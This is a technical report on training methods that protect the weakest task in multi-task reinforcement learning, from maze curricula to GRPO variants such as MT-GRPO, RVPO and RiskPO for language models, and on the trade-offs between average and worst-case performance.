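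ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training in the key world. The regret estimate used the highest return ever observed in a maze as the best achievable return. Mazes with many keys have few chests, so the agent rarely got a high return there by chance, and this value stayed too low. The adversary therefore overlooked the mazes that the agent most needed to train on. DRATS's default reference could fail in the same way.

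An adversary must also be able to find or build the rare tasks. PLR only replays mazes that have already come up, so it can't help if the cheese is always in the corner. Agents trained with ACCEL learned the true goal even then, provided that ACCEL's edits could move the cheese. The rewards in the rare mazes must also be correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this but say it may not hold in practice. If the reward function was wrong in unusual situations, training on them would teach the wrong behaviour.

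## Protecting the weakest task when training language models

Most of the methods so far come from work on robots, games and mazes. Developers also apply reinforcement learning to language models after pretraining, to improve their reasoning. In this setting, a task is a family of problems, such as logic puzzles or chemistry questions, and a rollout is one answer to one problem, called a *prompt*. In the simplest case, a program checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, so the task value is the model's accuracy on that family. A model trained on several families can end up like policy A, excellent at most of them and useless at one.

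### How GRPO scores answers

*Flat-RLVR* (2026) describes group-relative methods as the dominant way to train on rewards of this kind. The original one is *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and GRPO compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

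If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58, so training makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely. GRPO uses the group's mean as the baseline, so it needs no critic.

### Two problems for worst-task training

If the answers to a prompt are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient. This happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$ for a prompt that the model solves with probability $p$.

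| Success rate on the prompt | No gradient with 8 answers | No gradient with 72 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | Almost never |
| 5% | 66% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 92% | 49% |

*Reasoning Arena* (2026) reports that all-wrong groups are very common early in training and that all-right groups become more common as the model improves. It proposes using differences in the reasoning within both kinds of group as a training signal.

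DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards these groups and draws new prompts. This works well for a single task, but with several it skews the training data. Suppose two tasks each supply half of the prompts, and DAPO discards 80% of the first task's groups and 20% of the second's. The first task then makes up only a fifth of what is left. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (November 2026), a study of how reinforcement learning changes skills that a model already has, filtered more strictly and trained only on tasks that the initial model solved on some attempts but not all. In a mixture meant to protect weak tasks, that rule would remove the problems that the initial model always fails.

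The other problem is that TR-MAML and similar methods raise a task's weight when its loss is high, but GRPO's loss does not measure how well the model is doing. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out that it can be zero both when every answer is wrong and when every answer is right. In fact, the advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the loss, leaving aside any KL penalty, is zero at every success rate until an update changes the model. An adversary that relied on it couldn't distinguish a task the model has mastered from one it fails completely. Ramesh and colleagues therefore set the task weights from the rewards and use the GRPO loss only to train the model.

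### A limit on the differences between tasks

Ramesh and colleagues start from a constrained version of the average objective. With $K$ tasks, they look for the model with the highest mean task value among those whose task values differ by at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_\pi\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} V_k(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |V_k(\pi) - V_j(\pi)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } k, j.$$

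Taken literally, this can rule out a better policy. In the ten-task example, policy B's values differ by up to 55 points. A policy that scored 100 on the first nine tasks and 40 on the tenth would be better than B on every task, but its values would differ by 60, so a limit of 55 would exclude it and allow B.

The objective that the paper goes on to use is more sensible. It replaces the constraint with an adversary who chooses a mix of tasks $z$ and pays for moving away from an equal mix:

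$$\max_\pi\ \min_z\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k V_k(\pi) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|z_k - \frac{1}{K}\right|.$$

Moving weight from one task to the worst task costs $\varepsilon$ per unit of weight and lowers the mean by the difference between their values. The adversary therefore takes weight only from tasks that are more than $\varepsilon$ above the worst. Working this out gives

$$\max_\pi\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \min\left\{V_k(\pi),\ \min_j V_j(\pi) + \varepsilon\right\}.$$

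This is the mean of the task values after capping each one at $\varepsilon$ above the lowest. With $\varepsilon = 0$ it equals the lowest task value, and with a large $\varepsilon$ it equals the ordinary mean. Of the three policies in the example, C scores highest when $\varepsilon$ is below about 11, B when it is between 11 and 88, and A when it is above 88. At $\varepsilon = 55$, the policy that is better than B on every task now scores 89.5, compared with 79 for B.

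### When the weights collapse onto one task

With $\varepsilon = 0$, a natural algorithm keeps a number $\xi_k$ for each task, takes the softmax of these numbers as the weights, and updates them by

$$\xi_k \leftarrow \xi_k - \beta\, z_k\left(V_k - \sum_j z_j V_j\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the step size. Tasks below the current weighted average gain weight. Ramesh and colleagues tried this on three kinds of puzzle. Countdown asks for a sum that reaches a target number, Zebra is a logic puzzle about who owns what, and ARC asks for the rule behind three examples. The weight on the worst task quickly rose close to 1 and stayed there until another task became the worst. Countdown received almost no weight after the first few steps.

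Even a small difference between tasks will eventually cause the collapse if it persists, because every update here adds to the last until nearly all the weight is on one task. ERAM and DRATS instead calculate their weights from current returns or gaps, so a small difference between two tasks leads to only a small difference in weight.

To prevent this, MT-GRPO, the paper's algorithm, also considers how fast each task is improving. It replaces $V_k$ in the update with

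$$s_k = I_k + \lambda V_k,$$

where $I_k$ is the change in task $k$'s GRPO objective over the latest update. A task gains weight if its score is low or if it has stopped improving, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on the worst task, so it has the opposite effect to a larger $\varepsilon$.

This signal comes from asking which weights would make the next update as good as possible for the least favoured task. Let $g_k$ be the gradient for task $k$. For small steps, the best weights minimise

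$$\frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \sum_k z_k g_k \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k V_k.$$

Averaging the two conflicting gradients from the start of the report, $(10, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$, made the second task worse. With $\lambda = 0$, the best weights are about 0.10 and 0.90, which give an update of $(0.08, 0.90)$, and both tasks improve at a rate of 0.82. If the second task's accuracy were 50 points lower than the first's and $\lambda$ were 0.2, the weights would shift until the second task improved faster than the first by $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. MT-GRPO approximates this solution by taking one small step towards it at each update, and it uses the measured improvements instead of comparing the gradients directly.

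The model also stops improving on tasks it has mastered, and only the reward term distinguishes these from tasks on which it is stuck. Setting $\lambda$ too low could therefore waste training on mastered tasks.

### Making the weights count

Good weights are not enough if the filter then removes most of a task's prompts. When Ramesh and colleagues used the new weights without correcting for this, ARC's weight averaged about 0.80, but ARC supplied only about 45% of the prompts that produced a gradient.

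Their *ratio-preserving sampler* fixes the proportions after filtering:

1. Use the weights to draw a target number of prompts for each task.
2. Generate answers to three times as many prompts as the batch needs, with extra prompts from tasks that usually lose many to the filter.
3. Discard the prompts with no gradient, and count how many remain for each task.
4. Draw more prompts for any task that is short of its target, and repeat up to a fixed number of rounds.

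In the earlier example with discard rates of 80% and 20%, step 2 multiplies the first task's share by $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ and the second's by 1.25. Four-fifths of the new prompts then come from the first task, and the two tasks contribute equally after filtering. The multiplier can't exceed 5, so a task that loses more than 80% of its prompts depends on the extra rounds. Drawing more prompts can't help with a task that the model never solves.

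### Results on puzzles and science questions

In the main experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on medium-difficulty versions of the three puzzles. Accuracy on the worst task was 28 points higher with MT-GRPO than with GRPO, and 6 points higher than with DAPO. They also tested MT-GRPO's two components separately.

| | Worst task | Average |
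|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| GRPO with adaptive weights only | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Ratio-preserving sampler with equal weights | 54.6% | 68.9% |
| MT-GRPO, $\lambda = 0.25$ | 58.8% | Higher than DAPO |

DAPO accounts for 22 of the 28 points, although it has no worst-task objective. Much of GRPO's weakness on the hardest puzzle therefore came from wasted prompts and other training details. Adding adaptive weights to the sampler gained another 4 points. Without the sampler, adaptive weights helped the worst task but lowered the average by 8 points.

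Filtering and redrawing prompts takes time, so comparing methods after the same number of hours is fairer to GRPO. The next table shows accuracy after 80 hours on two GPUs, which is how long GRPO took to finish its 720 steps.

| | GRPO | DAPO | MT-GRPO, $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst task after 80 hours | 34.5% | 43.2% | 53.6% |
| Average after 80 hours | 53.7% | 59.4% | 60.6% |
| Hours until the worst task reached 50% | Not reached | 98.0 | 38.6 |

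MT-GRPO took 10% longer per step than DAPO but needed far fewer steps. GRPO's worst-task accuracy is 34.5% here and 30.3% in the first table, though both figures are for a full run. Differences of two or three points in these experiments may therefore mean little.

In a second experiment, the same model was trained on nine tasks: easy, medium and hard versions of each puzzle. With $\lambda = 1.2$, accuracy on the worst task was 46.3%, 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. Average accuracy fell as $\lambda$ rose. High values of $\lambda$ mainly improved accuracy on the hard Zebra puzzles, while low values improved it on hard puzzles in general at the expense of the easy ones. Training on the puzzle families one after another reached at most 41.1% on the worst task, and the model lost some of its accuracy on the earlier families.

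Ramesh and colleagues also tried a simpler way to keep the task weights from collapsing, which pulls them back towards equality at every update. On three tasks, it matched MT-GRPO on the worst task and had a higher average. On nine tasks, a moderate pull did worse than MT-GRPO with a high $\lambda$, and a strong pull did worse than DAPO. So the evidence that tracking improvement helps comes mainly from the larger set of tasks.

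In the nine-task experiment, a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1, and the filter kept prompts whose answers differed only in format. If all eight answers to a prompt are wrong but two are well formatted, GRPO gives those two an advantage of 1.73, the same as it would give two correct answers out of eight, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The model may therefore have learned only about formatting from some of the hard prompts that passed the filter. *Learning What vs. Learning How* leaves out this division because it inflates advantages in groups whose rewards barely differ.

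The method also worked on a larger model and a more varied mixture. Qwen2.5-7B trained for 150 steps on competition mathematics, ARC, and chemistry and physics questions. Its accuracy on ARC, the worst task, was 15.0% with GRPO, 25.0% with DAPO and 37.6% with MT-GRPO at $\lambda = 0.2$. MT-GRPO reached DAPO's final level in 5.5 hours instead of 13.3. OLMo-3, another seven-billion-parameter model, scored 45.8% on the worst of four science subjects. Several other methods peaked and then got worse during this run, but MT-GRPO did not.

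Ramesh and colleagues note that MT-GRPO protects only the tasks in the training mixture, and that its weights are reliable only when a program can check the answers. Like other methods that rank tasks by reward, MT-GRPO also keeps giving extra weight to a task whose reward is low but cannot rise any further. The second signal raises that weight even more because the task has stopped improving.

### Grouping prompts by difficulty

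MT-GRPO needs a task label for every prompt, and a task's average score can be high even when the model fails the hardest problems in that task. A developer can instead sort prompts by how often the current model solves them and treat each band of success rates as a task. This requires no labels and groups hard problems together regardless of subject.

The worst-task objective works differently when prompts are grouped into bands by how often the model currently solves them. The average success rate in a band for prompts solved less than 10% of the time will always be below 10%, however good the model becomes, because prompts leave the band as the model improves on them. The prompts that remain are increasingly those that the model can't solve at all, so if an adversary put all its weight on that band, the model would mostly train on groups that give no gradient. To be useful, the weights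 have to extend to prompts that the model sometimes solves.

Developers can also vary the number of answers per prompt. A prompt that the model solves 5% of the time gives a gradient in 34% of groups of eight answers, but in 81% of groups of 32. Developers can keep the total number of answers the same by sampling fewer for prompts that the model nearly always solves. The gradient is most precise when the number of answers per prompt in each band is proportional to the standard deviation of a single answer's contribution, so a band with four times the variance gets twice as many answers per prompt.

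Two other recent methods change what the model learns from without using a worst-task objective. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's accuracy on a separate target set to learn which training prompts to sample, with a penalty for rollouts that add little information. It reports higher accuracy and less wasted sampling on six mathematics benchmarks. Its objective is still an average, so it protects a weak task only if that task makes up a good part of the target set. *HARGO* (2026), designed for a mixture of tasks in high-performance computing, weights individual answers instead of prompts. The weights depend on how clearly the rewards separate the answers and how likely the answers are under the reference model.

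*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey of GRPO and its extensions, describes several released models trained with rewards from multiple domains. QwQ was trained with automatic checks for mathematics and coding, and with general reward models added in later stages. GLM-4.5V was trained with a unified reward system for many domains. Combining rewards does not by itself favour the weakest domain. The survey also cites a training report that found that a weak reward signal for one capability can disrupt training in all domains. This is a particular danger for worst-task methods, because if a faulty checker rejected correct answers, its task would look like the worst and receive most of the training.

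### Balancing the criteria for a single answer

One answer can also have several rewards, for example for being correct, safe and well formatted. Adding them up lets a high score on one make up for failure on another. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, call this *constraint neglect*. Their method first normalises each reward within the group, as GRPO does for a single reward. An answer with normalised scores $Z_1, \dots, Z_M$ then receives the advantage

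$$-\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-\kappa Z_j}\right).$$

This is ERAM's smoothed minimum, with $\kappa = 1/\tau$, applied to the criteria for one answer instead of to tasks. Suppose one answer scores 1 on correctness and −1 on safety, and another scores 0 on both. Their averages are equal, but with $\kappa = 1$ the first has an advantage of −0.43 and the second has an advantage of 0. When the scores are close together, the formula is approximately their mean minus $\kappa/2$ times their variance, which explains the name, reward-variance policy optimisation.

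Montero and colleagues trained models on medical questions, with another language model judging each answer on 5 to 17 criteria. The table gives a 14-billion-parameter model's scores on HealthBench, a separate set of 5,000 medical questions. Each score is the mean of five training runs, shown with its standard deviation.

| Reward for each answer | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
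| One overall score (GRPO) | 0.242 ± 0.011 | 0.143 ± 0.117 |
| Average of normalised criteria (GDPO) | 0.207 ± 0.032 | 0.042 ± 0.084 |
| Strict minimum | 0.243 ± 0.005 | 0.157 ± 0.077 |
| RVPO | 0.254 ± 0.017 | 0.217 ± 0.044 |

At the best checkpoint, RVPO's lead over the other methods, except GDPO, is small compared with the variation between runs. Its main advantage is that its performance declined less by the end of training. Montero and colleagues chose $\kappa$ with the end of training in mind, using a smaller model on the same medical benchmark, and this choice may favour RVPO somewhat.

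Another experiment simulated an unreliable judge by randomising the scores for one criterion. The strict minimum gave that criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, because a noisy score is often the lowest, while RVPO gave it 1.2 times. Worst-task methods face the same problem when they estimate task values from too few rollouts.

Another difficulty is that criteria stop being informative at different times. *SAW* (2026) reports that when a model learned to use tools, the correctness scores of its answers soon stopped varying much relative to their mean, while the format scores kept varying for most of training. *SAW* therefore changes the weights of the criteria during training.

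RVPO doesn't protect hard tasks. It compares answers to the same prompt with each other, so if all the answers to a hard prompt are equally bad on every criterion, every normalised score is zero.

### Emphasising poor outcomes

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is closer to CVaR. It argues that training on average reward concentrates on answers the model already finds likely and stops exploring too early. A single right-or-wrong reward has no useful tail, so RiskPO groups questions into bundles of five and scores each bundle by the number of correct answers. Bundles in the lowest 20% of scores get extra weight, those in the middle 60% get normal weight, and those in the highest 20% get no weight.

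Suppose the 20% and 80% quantiles are two and four correct answers, and the lowest scores get double weight. Going from no correct answers to one then raises a bundle's advantage by 2. Going from two to three raises it by 1, and going from four to five adds nothing.

Bundling also gives a nonzero advantage to answers to questions that the model gets wrong every time, but the resulting updates cancel out on average. All the answers to such a question add zero to their bundles, so their advantages depend only on which answers to other questions they are randomly bundled with. Any progress on these questions has to come from skills learned elsewhere or from more varied answers.

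Ren and colleagues used RiskPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, and it averaged 46.7% over six hard benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for DAPO and 40.4% for GRPO. The largest gain over DAPO was 6.7 points, or two more problems solved, on a competition with 30 problems. The training curves are more informative, showing that RiskPO and GRPO had almost the same mean reward but RiskPO did clearly better on the lowest-scoring bundles of problems. When they reversed the method to emphasise the highest-scoring bundles, accuracy on an easier benchmark levelled off at about 54%, while the original reached 56%.

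Like EPOpt, RiskPO mixes risk between tasks with risk within them. It also adds up scores within each bundle, so it doesn't guarantee performance on any particular subject.

### Shifts in the prompts people send

Developers can't automatically check many of the qualities they want in a chatbot, so they train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applies distributionally robust optimisation to both steps, in case users' prompts differ from those in the training data.

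Mandal and colleagues let the adversary choose any distribution of prompts within a distance $\rho$ of the original. The distance is *total variation*, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a batch of ten prompts with $\rho = 0.1$, the adversary moves all the weight from the prompt with the best result to the one with the worst, whose weight doubles. MT-GRPO penalizes its adversary in proportion to the same distance, measured from an equal mix of tasks, while Mandal and colleagues set a fixed limit on it. Their method works with individual prompts and needs no task labels.

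They trained models with two and seven billion parameters on one preference dataset and tested them on two others. The robust reward models were more accurate on average, with a marked gain on reasoning questions, and robust training also improved the chatbot on the new prompts. The convergence proofs assume much simpler models, whose rewards are linear in a fixed set of features.

This method is sensitive to chance when applied to single prompts. The algorithm judges how well the chatbot handles each prompt from one answer, so one unlucky answer can double a prompt's weight. Rewards may also not be comparable between prompts. They are fitted to people's choices between answers to the same prompt, and adding 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt would fit those choices equally well. A low reward therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbot handles a prompt badly.

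## What protecting hard tasks costs in average performance

The policy that is best on the average objective has the highest possible mean task value, so protecting hard tasks can't raise the mean above that value and often lowers it. RoML raised the mean in only 5 of its 18 comparisons, and a larger λ lowered MT-GRPO's average accuracy.

Ordinary training only approximates the highest possible average return, so a robust method can still finish with a higher mean. In Park and colleagues' maze, the average-reward agent never found the policy that collects every item. In Corrado and colleagues' experiments, equal sampling gave the hard tasks too little training, and training more on them raised both the mean and the lowest returns. Test tasks can also differ from training tasks, as they did with Omniglot's new alphabets, and maximizing the average over the training tasks doesn't guarantee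 a high average over a different mix.

### The frontier between mean and tail

Each achievable policy can be plotted as a point, with its mean task value on one axis and its lowest task value on the other. The *frontier* consists of the policies that can't improve on one measure without losing on the other. In the ten-task example, moving from policy A to policy B raises the lowest value by 30 points and lowers the mean by 11, or about 0.4 points of mean for each point gained. Moving from B to C raises the lowest value by 10 points and lowers the mean by 39, or 3.9 points for each point gained.

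This growing loss in average performance is a general pattern if a policy can toss a coin at the start of each rollout to choose which of two other policies to follow. An even mixture of A and B has a mean of 84.5 and a lowest value of 15, both halfway between those of A and B. A mixture's lowest value is never below the average of the two policies' lowest values, so each further point of protection lowers the mean by at least as much as the one before. The same is true when protection is measured by CVaR.

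The frontier can also be a single point. If a policy is given the task label and its network is large enough to treat every task separately, the best policy does as well as possible on all of them, so it has the highest mean, CVaR and minimum. In the example, this policy has a mean of 94 and a lowest value of 40. A trade-off among labelled tasks is therefore a sign that the network is too small or that training has not found the best policy.

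When the agent can't see which task it faces, protecting the hardest task can unavoidably lower average performance. Suppose the unseen goal in the earlier T-shaped maze, with its rewards of 1 and −1, is on the left 60% of the time. Always turning left has a mean of 0.2 and a lowest task value of −1. Choosing a direction by coin toss earns 0 on average wherever the goal is. A larger network or more training cannot remove this trade-off.

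### Larger networks

If tasks compete for capacity in a small network, a larger one should reduce the trade-off. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) widened a plain network with three hidden layers until it had about as many parameters as specialised multi-task designs. It matched or beat them on Meta-World's ten-task and fifty-task versions, where one of those designs, MOORE, had success rates of 83.2% and 72.0%. Widening the plain network more continued to help, but with diminishing returns.

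Most of the benefit came from the larger critic. With a critic 1,024 units wide, the agent did about as well when its policy network was reduced to 400 or 200 units. Shrinking the critic instead made performance much worse, probably because the critic has to predict returns for every task. In training on ten tasks, the largest networks had the most dormant neurons, a sign that they were losing the ability to learn, but with fifty tasks there were almost none.

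These results don't show whether the hardest tasks improved. The main measure is an interquartile mean, which excludes the highest and lowest quarters of the scores.

*Balancing Average and Worst-case Accuracy in Multitask Learning* (Michel, Ruder and Yogatama, 2021) plots average accuracy against worst-task accuracy on the CIFAR-100 image collection, split into 20 tasks of five classes each. With a small network, ordinary worst-task training lowered the average. The paper's own method, Lookahead-DRO, reached a similar worst-task accuracy without that loss. The differences between methods were smaller with larger networks, as expected if the trade-off comes from limited network capacity.

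However, the plot may make Lookahead-DRO look better than it is. It shows the best test results from all checkpoints and settings, and Michel and colleagues tried nine settings for their method, five for worst-task training and one for equal weighting, so Lookahead-DRO had more chances to reach the frontier by luck.

### Conflicting gradients and the dispute over weighted sums

The trade-off may also arise because the tasks' gradients conflict. PCGrad, from Yu and colleagues, removes the opposing components, in random order when there are several tasks. In algorithms with a critic, it corrects both the critic's and the policy's gradients.

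In the earlier example with gradients $(10, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$, the corrected gradients add up to

$$(5, 6) = 1.1 \times (10, 0) + 6 \times (-1, 1).$$

So for this update, PCGrad has the same effect as multiplying the first task's gradient by 1.1 and the second's by 6. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that PCGrad is always equivalent to a weighted sum of the task gradients with changing weights. With more than two tasks, those weights are partly random.

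Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad and several similar methods with a plain sum of the tasks' losses. None consistently did better than the sum on image problems or on Meta-World. On Meta-World's fifty-task version, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad. Earlier papers had reported an advantage for PCGrad, but Kurin and colleagues believe the plain sum did badly in the original comparison because its rewards were not normalised.

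They suggest that gradient methods help mainly by reducing overfitting. On 40 face-recognition tasks, with no other protection against overfitting, the plain sum overfitted sooner than the gradient methods but matched them when its training was stopped early.

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) replied in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that when a network is too small to fit every task, weighted sums may be unable to reach some points on the frontier, whatever the weights. In the earlier three-action example, action 3 earns 1 in both tasks. But with weights $w$ and $1-w$, either action 1 or action 2 scores at least 1.5, so no weighted sum selects action 3. A policy that can toss a coin between actions 1 and 2 loses nothing, because it earns 1.5 on average in both tasks, but a network that must give one fixed answer could miss a good compromise.

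Tuning the weights also takes a lot of compute. *AutoScale* (2025) notes that even efficient searches need several training runs and proposes a way to find good weights in one.

In *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested seven multi-task methods on 50 manipulation and 20 locomotion tasks, running thousands of simulations in parallel. The choice of multi-task method mattered less than whether the underlying algorithm learned only from fresh data or also from stored data. Gradient conflicts mostly affected the critic, which fits the finding that a larger critic helps most.

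Khosrowshahli, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning*, found large gains on some problems. When they trained a model to design molecules with three desired properties, multi-objective reinforcement learning raised the share that met all three criteria from 23.5% to 54.1%. This measure depends on each molecule's weakest property, whereas Kurin and colleagues compared average success. Gradient methods could therefore help the weakest objective even if they do little for the average.

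For language models, researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning causes much conflict between tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that the parameter changes for different tasks were almost at right angles. They attribute this partly to GRPO's advantages, which add up to zero within a group and so cancel whatever the gradients of all the answers have in common. Training on four subjects one after another raised the mean score from 41.0% to 49.1%, while training on a mixture raised it to 45.3%.

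*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that gradient conflicts do limit training on a mixture of domains. The conflicts vary greatly between parts of the network, so the paper applies PCGrad to each part separately. Correcting the whole network at once can also change parts where the gradients don't conflict. These findings may be compatible with those of Zhu and colleagues, who compared the total changes from separate runs, because gradients can conflict at individual updates even if those totals barely overlap.

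### More practice or more weight

How much protecting a hard task lowers average performance also depends on whether the other tasks get more training steps than they need. In the earlier example, 19 million steps are enough for all ten tasks, so moving spare steps from the easy tasks to the hard one doesn't lower the average. With 12 million, every possible split leaves at least one task with too few steps.

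An algorithm can practise a hard task more often (*resampling*, as in DRATS) or multiply its updates (*reweighting*, as in TR-MAML), and reweighting makes the updates noisier. Suppose there are ten tasks, the hardest has weight $q_i = 1/2$, and the others have weight $1/18$ each. If the gradient from one rollout has variance $\sigma^2$ in every task, then with $N$ rollouts the variance of the update is

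$$\text{resampling: } \sum_i q_i^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{q_i N} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad \text{reweighting: } \sum_i q_i^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{N/10} \approx 2.8\,\frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

Reweighting therefore needs 2.8 times as many rollouts for the same precision, and more if the hard task is also the noisiest. This helps explain why the reweighted version of DRATS learned so slowly. Corrado and colleagues add that it fell behind even ordinary training partly because it put less weight on the easy mazes, so it solved them later and gained less from skills that carry over to the hard one.

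Extra practice doesn't help if the policy never finds a reward. Multi-task training alone did not solve this problem on Joshi and colleagues' parkour tasks, where rewards were sparse. The robot had to start on the easiest terrain and move to harder terrain after getting at least 80% of the way across.

### Why gains in training may not carry over

Resampling adds information only if it produces new data. A simulator can generate new data, but resampling a fixed dataset only repeats its examples, which a large network may memorise.

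Sagawa, Koh and colleagues showed how this can defeat the worst-task objective in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Their method, group DRO, minimises the highest loss among groups of training examples. In one dataset, the network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds usually appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed one on land. The other datasets involved hair colour in photographs and logical relations between sentences.

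| Test accuracy | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, usual settings | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Birds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Hair colour, usual settings | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Hair colour, strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Sentences, usual settings | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
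| Sentences, early stopping | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With the usual settings, both methods fitted almost every training example in every group. All the losses were then close to zero, so it hardly mattered which group had the most weight. Group DRO helped on the bird dataset but made little or no difference on the other two.

A strong penalty on large parameters, or stopping training early, prevented the networks from fitting all the training data, so the objective determined which groups they fitted well. With this regularisation, group DRO had 0.7 to 1.3 points lower average accuracy than ordinary training at its usual settings, but 12 to 46 points higher accuracy on the worst group.

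Small groups still lost more accuracy between training and testing. On the bird data, even with the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy fell by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding $C/\sqrt{n}$ to the loss of a group with $n$ examples, where $C$ is a constant that the user tunes. This adds ten times as much to the loss of a group of 100 examples as to that of a group of 10,000.

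Reinforcement learning has the same problem when the training tasks are a small sample of those the policy will be used on. With 100 fixed training tasks and $\alpha = 0.05$, only five tasks determine CVaR at any moment, and a large network could learn the peculiarities of each. RoML's experiments largely avoided this by drawing new tasks for every batch. The risk is greater for a language model trained repeatedly on a fixed set of prompts.

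### Tasks that can't improve

Michel and colleagues' language experiment shows how the worst-task objective can lower average performance when the worst task has little room for improvement. They trained one model on text in 39 languages and measured its *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Some languages are harder to predict than others, so they also trained a separate model for each language and calculated how much worse the shared model did in comparison.

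| | Mean perplexity | Worst perplexity | Mean shortfall | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixing | 23.9 | 48.7 | 128% | 198% |
| Worst-task training | 24.5 | 35.1 | 143% | 287% |
| Worst-task training on shortfall | 23.9 | 50.7 | 127% | 169% |
| Lookahead-DRO | 23.6 | 55.5 | 126% | 192% |

Worst-task training greatly improved the worst perplexity, but it did so by concentrating on languages that are hard for any model, and other languages fell much further short of the perplexity they could have reached. Training on this shortfall instead avoided the problem and barely worsened average perplexity, but it required 39 extra models.

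Lookahead-DRO does not need these models. It estimates how a small training step on each task would change the losses on all tasks, then chooses the weights that should give the lowest worst loss after the step. If the worst task has stopped improving and the other tasks don't affect it, every choice of weights gives the same worst loss, and the method returns to equal weights.

Errors in the training data can also make a task look hard. In *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave some tasks random labels. They found that methods that favour high losses put most of the weight on the randomly labelled tasks, which hurt performance on the correctly labelled ones. The paper's alternative, ExcessMTL, weights tasks by *excess risk*, the gap between a task's loss and the lowest achievable loss, which is analogous to regret. It estimates this gap as $s^2/2h$,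 where $s$ is the slope of the loss and $h$ is its curvature.

Suppose a task's loss is $5 + (\theta - 3)^2$, where the 5 comes from wrong labels. At $\theta = 1$ the loss is 9, the slope is −4 and the curvature is 2. The estimate is therefore $16/4 = 4$, which is exactly the part of the loss that training can remove.

When He and colleagues made all the labels random in one of four image-classification tasks, the other adaptive methods failed completely, while ExcessMTL continued to do well on the three clean tasks. Equal weighting was almost as robust on a simpler dataset but did worse than most adaptive methods on this dataset. ExcessMTL uses the slope of a task's loss to estimate how much the task can still improve. This would be a serious problem in reinforcement learning, because the slope is also zero when a policy has never found a reward on a task, so the task would look finished.

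### Choosing whose failures count

Choosing $\alpha$, or a similar setting such as $\tau$ or $\lambda$, is partly a value judgement because it determines how much some people lose so that others can gain. With $\alpha = 0.2$, for example, CVaR rises if policy B's score on the tenth task improves even slightly, even if its score on each of the first eight tasks falls from 85 to 80.

One compromise is to maximise $(1-w)$ times the mean plus $w$ times CVaR, so that every task has some weight. With $\alpha = 0.2$, B scores higher than A on this objective when $w$ is above 0.69. Experiments can measure how much each choice of $w$ lowers average performance, but can't determine which $w$ is right.

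Corrado and colleagues say they spread the shortfall evenly because they assume that all tasks are equally important, which is a value judgement. Michel and colleagues argue that judging models only by their average performance hides failures on underrepresented groups and helps marginalise them.

There is also a good case for the average objective. If every use of a policy matters equally and returns measure benefit correctly, maximizing the average return produces the greatest total benefit. It also gives the highest expected return to someone who is equally likely to face any of the tasks. If the ten tasks were ten groups of patients and the points were months of life, choosing C over B would take 400 months from nine groups and give 10 to the tenth.

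The average also doesn't depend on how designers divide situations into tasks. Suppose a car scores 100 on dry roads and 0 on icy roads, and both are equally common. The mean is 50 whether all roads count as one task or dry and icy roads count as two. The lowest task score is 50 with one task but 0 with two, so a worst-task method would protect drivers on icy roads only if designers had listed icy roads as a separate task.

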